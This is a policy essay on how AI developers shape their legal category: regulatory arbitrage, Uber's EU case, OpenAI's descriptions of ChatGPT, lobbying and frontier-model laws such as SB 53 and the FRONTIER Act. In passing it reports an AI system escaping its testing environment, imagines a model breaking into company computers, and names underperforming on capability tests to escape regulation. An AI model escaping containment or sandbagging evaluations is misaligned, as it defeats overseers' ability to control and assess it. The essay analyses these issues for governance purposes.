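AI developers can influence their legal category in two ways that crypto issuers have already tried. Some issuers restructured their sales to avoid the securities label, which legal scholars call regulatory arbitrage. Others lobbied for a statute that would put most of their business under a different agency. Scholars call this regulatory entrepreneurship when a firm's business plan depends on changing the law.

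### Two ideas from legal scholarship

Victor Fleischer, a tax law professor, wrote the best-known account of regulatory arbitrage. His abstract, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), describes it as exploiting a gap between a deal's economics and its regulatory treatment. The parties restructure the deal to cut regulatory costs without changing its economics much. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) repeats his example of a company that would run the same business whether it incorporated in Delaware or Bermuda, and picks Bermuda to save tax even though it would be better governed in Delaware.

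A firm can also switch categories without leaving the country. Pandora, an internet radio company, bought an ordinary broadcast station so that it would no longer count as purely digital and could pay lower music royalties. An AI developer would be doing something similar if it marketed a diagnostic chatbot as a wellness app. But if it also trained the chatbot to stop diagnosing, it would simply be complying with the law, because the product itself would have changed.

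Fleischer lists five limits on arbitrage: anti-avoidance rules, transaction costs, lawyers' concern for their reputations, ethics and politics. Pollman notes that Fleischer thinks the professional and ethical limits may be almost trivial in practice.

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) define regulatory entrepreneurs as firms that enter a business intending to change the law that governs it, and that treat this change as central to their plans. Unlike an arbitrageur, which can leave the law as it is, such a firm needs the law to change. Tesla, for example, decided from the start to sell its cars directly to customers, although many states required manufacturers to sell through independent dealers. Barry and Pollman add that the change need not be formal, because a regulator's credible promise not to enforce a rule serves the firm as well as repeal would.

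Critics of arbitrage, such as the law professor Kristelia García, object that it distorts behaviour and disadvantages firms that follow the rules. In earlier work, Barry put more of the blame on the rules, because arbitrage is possible only where they fail to match economic reality. A weakness of the concept is that it assumes a deal has a true substance to compare with its legal form. That is often plausible for a tax shelter, but people disagree about whether a chatbot that answers questions about chest pain is in substance a reference book, a device or a doctor, and anyone who accuses its developer of arbitrage has to assume an answer.

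Hughes, in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, argues that regulatory entrepreneurship is presumptively unethical in a democracy. He is writing about firms that openly violate regulations to turn them into dead letters. This criticism fits Uber, which reportedly ignored an early order to stop operating in San Francisco. It fits a chatbot developer less well while nobody has decided which rules apply, though it would fit one that kept breaking rules after a court had decided they applied. Barry and Pollman also have reservations about regulatory entrepreneurs, calling them "profit-seeking entities, not saints", and expect the strategy to make government more responsive to business interests.

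### Six methods and their signs

Firms have used six main methods to influence their category.

| Method | Sign that a firm is using it | An earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording claims and disclaimers | The description changes but the product doesn't | Munchee called its tokens "utility" tokens, and the SEC intervened anyway |
| Designing to an exclusion | A feature matches the words of a statute and does little else for users | Under the Cures Act, some software for doctors stays outside the FDA's power |
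| Growing before anyone settles the category | The firm launches without asking, carries on when told to stop and enlists its users | Teladoc kept treating patients in Texas until the legislature changed the law |
| Choosing the forum | The firm moves a dispute, its users or itself to a place with friendlier rules | Teladoc blocked the Texas board's rule by suing under federal antitrust law |
| Settling before precedent | The firm settles after losing a ruling on its category and before any appeal | *Garcia* remains one trial judge's view |
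| Lobbying for a regulator or for preemption | The firm asks Congress to name one agency and exclude others | Crypto companies backed the Clarity Act, which stalled in the Senate |

These signs don't prove a motive, and some of them have innocent explanations.

Rewording its claims costs a firm less than anything else on the list. Barry and Pollman describe how an entrepreneur can even create a legal grey area. If a statute's broad words plainly cover the business, the firm can still argue that officials weren't thinking of a business model that didn't yet exist. Chatbot developers can make this argument about nearly every statute older than 2022. The argument seems weaker since the gun-kit ruling, in which the Supreme Court applied a 1968 law to a newer product.

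Designing a product to fit a legal exclusion can make it work less well, and may help with only one legal test. Napster, an early music-sharing service, ran a central system, which made it an easy target for copyright suits. Pollman describes how its successor Gnutella had almost no centre, so nobody controlled the network, but it was unstable and slow. Kazaa then brought back some hierarchy to improve performance, and after litigation in the Netherlands its founders sold it to a company in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law. These designs gave the makers a defence against the claim that they controlled the copying, but not against a claim about intent. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that distributors of similar software could be liable because they had promoted it for copying music, partly to former Napster users.

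A firm that designs its product to qualify for an exclusion is sometimes doing what the legislature hoped for. For example, Congress excluded certain medical software if a doctor can review the basis for its recommendations. A developer that adds a clear explanation, even if only to qualify, makes a better product for doctors.

Uber is the standard example of growing first. Barry and Pollman report that it sometimes cut fares so far that it was effectively paying people to ride. When Virginia ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its users the responsible official's contact details, and hundreds wrote in. It also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told officials to leave its drivers alone. In New York, users sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped a plan to limit Uber's growth.

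Some of these wins didn't last. New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018. London refused Uber a new licence in 2017, partly because companies in its group had used software called Greyball to evade officials elsewhere. Uber won a shorter licence on appeal after changing its management there and agreeing to independent oversight. Pollman concludes that a firm also depends on public tolerance, which she calls a social licence, and can lose it through aggressive arbitrage.

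When the legal test is size, growth can bring a firm under stricter rules rather than make it too big to regulate. ChatGPT's popularity in Europe exposed it to the Digital Services Act's heaviest duties because it passed 45 million users. Fast growth alone doesn't show that a firm is trying to influence its legal category, since most firms want more customers.

Firms can choose a forum through their terms of use. Before the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms to make its American headquarters, rather than its Irish office, responsible for the data of 1.5 billion users outside Europe. The service those users received did not change. Plaintiffs also choose forums, usually by suing in a state with helpful precedents.

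Settlements are the hardest of these signs to interpret, because a bereaved family may want the case to end as much as the company does, and the terms are often secret. But a company that faces dozens of suits can settle those it expects to lose and appeal those it expects to win. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that this lets frequent litigants shape precedent over time. If chatbot developers did this consistently, appeals courts would mostly see the cases in which the evidence against the developers was weakest.

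### How Uber's description of itself failed

Uber called itself a technology company, and the rules it had to follow in Europe depended on whether the courts agreed. In October 2014 Élite Taxi, an association of licensed taxi drivers in Barcelona, sued Uber's Spanish company for unfair competition. Neither Uber nor its drivers, who were not professionals, had the licences that Barcelona's taxi rules required.

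Uber denied that it provided transport. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-434/15, Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi*, the company said it supplied smartphone users with a "user interface", meaning a computer program. The Spanish judge also quoted Uber's phrase "technological platform".

The description mattered because EU law protects "information society services", meaning services that a firm normally provides for payment, at a distance, electronically and at a user's individual request. Member states can restrict such a service from another member state only on limited grounds, and Uber operated from the Netherlands. Transport services don't get this protection. The Spanish judge thought that if EU law protected Uber as an online service, its conduct could not count as unfair competition, so he asked the EU's highest court which kind of service it was.

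In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the taxi drivers objected that classifying Uber was a question of fact, which only the Spanish court could decide. The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that the Spanish court had already established the facts, and that deciding which legal category they fitted was a matter of EU law.

The Court then accepted part of Uber's argument. Connecting a driver with a passenger is in principle a separate service from driving the passenger somewhere, and an app that only passes on booking information would normally count as an information society service. But the Court found that Uber did more than this, for two reasons:

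- Uber had created the supply and the demand. Without its app, these drivers would not have offered rides, and passengers would not have used them.
- Uber had "decisive influence" over the rides. It set at least the maximum fare, collected the money before paying the driver a part of it, and exercised some control over the quality of the cars and the drivers' conduct. It could exclude drivers who fell short.

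The Court concluded that the app was an integral part of an overall service whose main component was transport. Both directives that might have protected Uber therefore did not apply. The EU had no common rules for this kind of city transport, so each member state could regulate it. The ruling removed Uber's main argument that it didn't need a licence, though the Court did not order Uber to get one.

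Uber's description was accurate, since the company did supply an app and did not own the cars, but it failed because it left out how much Uber controlled. In later cases, the same court accepted similar descriptions from companies that controlled less. It classified Airbnb as an information society service in 2019, partly because Airbnb doesn't set the rents, and in 2020 it gave the same classification to a Romanian app that connected passengers with licensed taxi drivers.

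The reasoning behind this test is useful for judging any firm that calls itself an intermediary, although a US court deciding whether a chatbot is practising medicine would not apply the test itself. Character Technologies' model writes every reply, and the company decides which characters stay on the site, even if it can say that users invented them. This gives the company more control than Uber had over a conversation between a driver and a passenger.

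### What OpenAI says about ChatGPT

OpenAI has described ChatGPT in different ways to its users, its customers, the European Commission and several courts.

| Where | How OpenAI describes ChatGPT | Legal question it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | One of its "services", whose answers are no substitute for professional advice | Intended use; what users may reasonably rely on |
| Marketing | A capable helper with health, writing, coding and other work | Intended use; deceptive advertising |
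| EU user reports | A service whose search feature has well over 45 million monthly users | Size |
| Illinois court filings | A tool that predicts likely outputs and is not a person | Practice of law |
| Florida court filings | Not a product | Strict product liability |

Most of these statements are compatible. A firm can count the users of a search feature for one statute and deny that the same software is a product under another, because the definitions are unrelated. Calling ChatGPT a service in the terms of use also fits the Florida argument. OpenAI's announcements often call ChatGPT a product, but the company can answer that this is everyday business language, not a legal admission.

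The claims about health conflict more directly, because the terms and the marketing both bear on intended use. OpenAI called GPT-5 its best model yet for health-related questions when it released the model in August 2025, but said in the same announcement that ChatGPT doesn't replace a medical professional. In January 2026 it launched a health section within ChatGPT, to which users can connect their medical records, and said that it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI's wording is therefore fairly consistent. Someone who wanted the FDA to act would have to argue that the design suggests the product is meant for diagnosis, since people who upload test results often want to know what is wrong with them.

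OpenAI's arguments in court also conflict somewhat. In Illinois, the company describes ChatGPT as software that predicts likely text, while in Florida it has raised free speech as a defence. If the software only predicts the words and nobody at the company chose them, it is harder to argue that they are OpenAI's own expression. OpenAI can avoid this problem by relying on its users' right to receive information, which doesn't depend on who the speaker is. The word "tool" also creates a difficulty for OpenAI, because people usually think of a tool as a product, and the Florida plaintiffs will probably quote it.

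Under the US doctrine of judicial estoppel, a party that has persuaded one court to accept a position generally can't take a clearly inconsistent one in a later case. OpenAI does not appear to have won a ruling on any of these arguments yet, so the doctrine probably doesn't apply. It might apply if an Illinois judge accepted that ChatGPT is a mere tool and OpenAI then told a court elsewhere that ChatGPT is something more.

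OpenAI's statements mostly address different legal tests, so two different labels for ChatGPT don't prove that the company lied. A better check of its honesty is to compare its statements about the same fact, such as what it can see of its users' conversations or how far it controls the answers, because those should not change from one court to another.

### What the leading labs have asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he favored creating a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. Microsoft also supported licensing by a new agency that month. Google preferred to keep existing regulators in charge of their own sectors, with advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and argued against a "Department of AI".

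Two years later OpenAI asked for much lighter oversight. In March 2025 it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, under the Commerce Department, that would give developers a single point of contact and relief from state AI laws. In May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. In August OpenAI asked California's governor to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

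Anthropic also said in 2025 that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones. But it opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and endorsed California's frontier-model law. A firm's request for one federal overseer is therefore hard to interpret unless the firm also says what powers the overseer would have, because the overseer could be an agency that can refuse a licence or an office that signs voluntary agreements.

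In Congress, preemption of state AI laws has moved ahead of the choice of regulator. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would displace state AI laws for three years. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, says the draft would write existing federal programmes into law and take an "all-hands-on-deck" approach, which suggests many agencies rather than one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, says that Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and others are pushing for blanket preemption.

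Federal law requires firms to disclose what they spend on lobbying. Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, both records (Quartz, 2026). In the third quarter, the two companies and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*).

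These totals can't show how much the companies spent on influencing their category, because the filings list only broad topics and don't give the companies' positions on them. OpenAI's filing for the first quarter included copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing. Anthropic's included defence procurement and acceptable-use policies because it was in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) explains. In the second quarter, Anthropic's main topics included AI safety standards, which are closer to the question of who regulates AI, and its lobbyists met White House officials and members of both chambers of Congress, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

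Election spending is far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given to political groups by AI developers, executives and investors before the 2026 midterms, and says that these donors are closely following the crypto industry's example. The total includes donors who disagree about regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards, while the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund one that opposes most state regulation. According to a POGO article, some companies favour more oversight, although an advocate quoted in it says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

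### When the firm may be right

An old category can fit a new business badly, and the firm may be the only party with enough money and interest to object. The state laws that stopped Tesla from selling its own cars mainly protected dealers, and had lasted more than fifty years despite larger car companies' attempts to weaken them. Barry and Pollman argue that such laws persist because each one benefits a small group greatly and costs everyone else too little to be worth fighting. A company with millions of customers can overcome that inertia. The same argument applies to AI in licensed professions, where the people who define legal or medical practice are often those who would lose work to a chatbot.

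But the company may want a privilege of its own. Barry and Pollman also describe a campaign that spent more than $20 million on a ballot measure to legalise marijuana in Ohio. The measure would have given its backers the exclusive right to grow the drug for recreational use.

Regulators also choose convenient labels. The FCC repeatedly moved broadband between categories, and the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes after denying for decades that it had any. The US government avoided a lasting precedent on encryption by relaxing its rules before a rehearing, much as a company might settle a lawsuit. Both regulators and companies can have good reasons for changing a label, such as new evidence about nicotine in the FDA's case.

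Plaintiffs also try to influence how an AI system is classified. Nippon Life passed over the most obvious Illinois statute, and plaintiffs in San Francisco plead both negligence and product liability in case one fails. Courts allow this, and a family can't be expected to know in advance which classification a judge will accept.

Testing a label against the facts therefore makes more sense than rejecting it because of who proposed it. Barcelona's taxi drivers had a commercial interest in calling Uber a transport company, but the Court of Justice agreed with them.

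## Which regulator for frontier models

Most of the older categories give a regulator power once a firm has used a system in a particular way, made a claim about it or hurt someone. The most feared harms from frontier models are help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control, where a model acts in ways its developer can't stop. Some of these could happen before the developer has sold anything. In July 2026 Representative Erin Houchin said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

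Suppose the sample assistant's next model broke into a company's computers during testing. It would have no European users, so it couldn't be classified as a very large search engine. Nobody would have marketed it yet, so it would have no medical purpose for the FDA to examine. The company could sue for negligence, but only after the break-in. Legislatures have therefore started to write legal categories for the model itself or for the firm that trains it.

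### Laws that use a computation threshold

The EU, California and New York each have a law that applies according to how many arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. Engineers estimate this as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. If the sample assistant's model has 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 50 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^26 operations. A legislature that sets a threshold this way doesn't have to predict what people will use the model for, and a developer can tell before training starts whether the law will apply.

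The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models with "systemic risk" carry additional duties, and the Act presumes this risk once training exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or its number of business users.

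The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission gained these enforcement powers in August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines the developer as well as the model. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish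 and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the office a summary of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, but SB 53 does not let any state official stop a release.

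New York's RAISE Act was at first stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it to follow California's law, and the rewrite removed the ban. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and places a new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers.

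A bank regulator suits a law about a firm's conduct better than it would suit one about a model's abilities. The department has long supervised large firms continuously, charged them for the cost and enforced its own cybersecurity rules, none of which an emergency office usually does. But it has no record of testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

| Law | Overseer | Trigger | Sample assistant's developer | Strongest power |
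|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | 10^25 operations | 30 times over | Withdrawal from the market; fine of up to $60 million |
| SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in yearly revenue for the heavier duties | Over both | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services; attorney general | As in SB 53 | Over both | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

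The hospital that builds a triage tool on the model would not take on the developer's EU duties unless it retrained the model heavily. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For this model, that threshold would be 10^26 operations, which no hospital could afford.

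Illinois has since joined California and New York in passing a law on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The federal contest

In Washington, the debate over who should oversee frontier models now includes whether states may do so. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list those it considered most burdensome and to make some broadband funding depend on a state's AI laws. The order also asked for a legislative proposal that Congress could pass.

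The order doesn't preempt state law by itself, because a president can't displace a state statute without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The task force could argue that a state is regulating commerce beyond its borders. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the president's warning, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

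Congress has several competing plans.

| Measure | Regulator | What triggers its power | Strongest power | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order | Justice and Commerce Departments | A state law that the administration thinks too burdensome | A lawsuit; loss of some broadband money | None unless a court agrees |
| June 2026 draft bill | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A frontier model, with the main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Licensing the bodies that audit developers | Displaces laws on developing models for three years |
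| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce; the Secretary in emergencies | 10^26 operations, with higher tiers for revenue and spending | An order to stop developing, releasing or using a model | Displaces laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Cantwell's framework | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for standards; enforcer undecided | A frontier model, with closer review of dangerous abilities | Compulsory testing; penalties undecided | None until it becomes law |

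The June draft, the Great American AI Act, came from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would have put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that already evaluates models, in charge. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would have established CAISI in statute, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. PYMNTS describes the draft's preemption of state law as narrow, since states could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said that the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call found that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

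Obernolte and Trahan replaced it in July with a shorter bill that deals only with frontier models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. The details below come from the July text and may change, because Trahan released revisions on 19 November.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each higher tier has all the duties of the one below it. It counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates.

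| Tier | Threshold | Main added duties | Sample assistant's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours | Covered |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A safety framework, a yearly audit, registration and reports on internal use | Probably covered |
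| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed body | Probably not covered |

The top tier is for companies such as OpenAI. The sample assistant's developer would pass the revenue test if it had earned $2 billion in each of the past three years, but it would also need to have spent $10 billion on AI in that time, far more than it earned.

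The bill would require a large developer to register before it develops or runs a frontier model. Registration takes only a filing and a fee, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse it. No one would need approval to release a model. This approach avoids most of the constitutional problems that a licensing scheme would face, though an order against publishing a model's weights could still raise them.

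The strongest power belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without notice if there is no time to give it. This order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made new ones. It would also cover modified copies of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't evade the order by copying the model's abilities into a new one. Disobeying could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeys could go to prison for up to ten years.

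No existing US category gives a regulator comparable power over a model that nobody outside the developer has used. The definition of catastrophic risk limits that power, though, because it uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. An escaped model that has broken into a few companies might not meet them, even if nobody can predict what it will do next.

The licensed assessor checks whether a very large developer has "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is looser than it sounds, because a model that promised enormous medical benefits could pass with a risk that many people would refuse to accept. The Supreme Court rejected similar weighing in the tobacco case, but here Congress would expressly authorise it. The assessor would still have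 to estimate the benefits and the risk, both of which are very uncertain, and compare them.

### How much state law would survive

The bill forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The bill's text names none of them, and "new" is ambiguous. It could mean any duty beyond the federal ones, as the sponsors intend, or only duties that a state creates after the bill passes, in which case SB 53 would stand. A court would have to decide for itself which reading is best. The bill bars states from enforcing existing laws as well as adopting new ones, which favours the sponsors' reading.

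The preemption also covers more models than the federal duties do, because it applies to state rules about "an AI model", not just frontier models. A state therefore couldn't require catastrophic-risk disclosures from the developer of a model trained with 5×10^25 operations, even though the federal bill wouldn't require any. Using the same definition in both places would be a simple way to close this gap.

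States would keep other powers. The bill preserves generally applicable laws, so the product liability and negligence suits against OpenAI could probably continue. It also preserves state laws that protect children or govern how people use AI. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers under the federal statute, but their suits would pause if the US attorney general brought one over the same violations.

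Advocates of stricter rules disagree about the bargain. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in comments that Capitol Releases reproduces, and praised its narrower preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, told Senate leaders in September that federal law should set a floor and let states go further. They also wanted the government to set binding safety standards and to require independent evaluations before a developer uses a model internally. The FRONTIER Act would partly meet these demands. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each developer would identify its own risk thresholds and decide whether to release a model.

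The July text also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that any member of the public could report a safety incident confidentially, and argues that the real problem is that an employee who did so could lose their job. Both are partly right, because the reporting channel is for incidents. An employee who knew that a company's published risk report was false, but knew of no incident, would have no channel designed for that complaint and no protection.

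### The other proposals and the committee dispute

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that would rely on NIST. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that NIST would set standards for frontier models, and government and outside testers would then test the models continuously. Developers would have to report incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model improves itself or other models without human instruction. The framework has no legislative text, but it matters more since the midterm elections because Cantwell could chair the committee when Democrats take over the Senate in January.

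NIST would need a partner to enforce its standards. Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the Secretary of Commerce, notes that NIST builds consensus standards and is not a regulator. An aide told Roll Call that later discussions would settle how to enforce the framework. The choice of enforcer would matter more than the choice of standard-setter, since developers can ignore a standard if nobody can penalise them.

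On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for a bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An outline doesn't give any agency power or displace state law, so its effect depends on what the three representatives put into a bill.

Members are also arguing over whether a select committee should take up AI. The decision could affect which agency regulates frontier models, because committees usually prefer to give power to agencies they already oversee. Energy and Commerce handles interstate commerce and consumer protection, while the Science Committee oversees NIST. A select committee could consider AI as a whole, including its military uses. But select committees usually can't send bills to the floor unless the chamber gives them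 that power, so a new one might hold hearings while the standing committees kept control of the legislation.

*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) instead suggests a commission that would include committee leaders, former officials, developers and independent experts. It would report within six months on what the federal government's role should be. Some steps, such as placing independent reviewers inside AI companies, would begin immediately. The commission would bring in more expertise than most committees have, but it would also give members of Congress who don't want a law a respectable reason to wait.

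All these bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first. The next Congress may want stricter rules, but Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, points out that any bill will have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Unless two-thirds of both chambers would override him, the administration will have a large say in who regulates and what happens to state law.

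### Defining the model, the use or the firm

A law on frontier AI can define the thing it regulates in several ways, and each leaves a different escape.

| What the law defines | Example | What it misses | Cheapest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, by computation | AI Act; SB 53 | Dangerous models that need little training | Train just under the limit |
| The model, by ability | June 2026 executive order | Abilities that nobody tests for | Do badly on the test |
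| The use | The AI Act's list of high-risk uses | Harm before anyone uses the model | Disclaim or block the use |
| The firm | The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers | Small developers | Keep revenue or spending low |
| The weights, as an export | January 2025 Commerce Department rule | Use at home, and remote access from abroad | Publish the weights |

Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which activates 37 billion parameters per token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that took about 3.3×10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. A month later, DeepSeek released a reasoning model built on V3 that rivalled OpenAI's best public one at the time. Specialised models may need even less computation. Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute released in 2025, took roughly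 2×10^24 operations, and because it isn't a general-purpose model, these laws probably wouldn't cover it at any size.

Testing models' abilities addresses the danger more directly. An executive order of June 2026 told several agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Treasury, to set up a classified process for assessing AI systems' cyber abilities and deciding which ones are "covered frontier models", according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. This process could cover a small model that is very good at hacking. But agencies can classify a model only after it has been built and tested, and a developer can't use a secret test to check whether its model is covered. The process also doesn't cover biological weapons. The government could use a threshold in computing operations to choose which models to test, then use the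 results to decide which duties apply.

Defining a system's use works well for a hospital's triage tool, where the main danger is relying on a wrong recommendation, but badly for the harms from frontier models. Someone who wants help with a weapon won't describe the use honestly, and a model that escapes during testing isn't in use.

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the best-known case for regulating the firm rather than each model, much as bank supervisors examine the whole bank instead of approving each loan. They argue that much of the risk comes from a developer's overall conduct, such as how well it guards its weights, how it uses unreleased models and whether it listens to its own safety staff. A rule about one model may not cover any of this conduct. They suggest a trigger based on what a company spends on AI research and development,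 which would spare start-ups and wouldn't need revision each time engineers found a more efficient way to train models.

The case for firm-based regulation is persuasive for loss of control, which seems most likely to begin inside a few rich companies with the most advanced unreleased models. It's weaker for weapons, because a small laboratory or a user who retrains a published model could create that danger with little money. A firm-based law might also cover a large company that spends billions on AI for warehouses or films but has no frontier model. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by also requiring the company to have a frontier model, but this brings back the weaknesses of the computation threshold.

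### Trying to escape each definition

The developer of the sample assistant could try to train its next model with fewer than 10^26 operations. With the same 1 trillion parameters, it would have to cut its training data from 50 trillion tokens to about 16 trillion. The resulting model would usually be worse, although the developer could recover some of the loss with better data, or by letting the model do more computation each time it answers, which the American laws don't count. The cut would not help in the EU, where the model would still be at almost ten times the limit. A company that cared only about American rules might find this worthwhile, particularly as training methods improve.

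Regulators therefore need to be able to move the threshold. The European Commission can change its figure and designate individual models below it. The FRONTIER Act would allow only increases, and would have the Under Secretary review every two years whether one is justified. Increases would protect small companies as computation gets cheaper. But if better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a fifth of the computation, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it without a new statute. Letting the Under Secretary do so after public comment would clearly improve the bill, which already requires the office to consider advances in efficiency.

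A developer that keeps a model inside the company has a better chance of avoiding regulation in Europe than in America. The AI Act's duties mostly depend on placing a model on the EU market, and the Act excludes research and development before that. Its preamble indicates that models with systemic risk should always be subject to its duties, but a developer that used a model only to help build the next one could reasonably argue that it had placed nothing on the market. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both cover developers from the start of training and require large ones to report on the risks of internal use.

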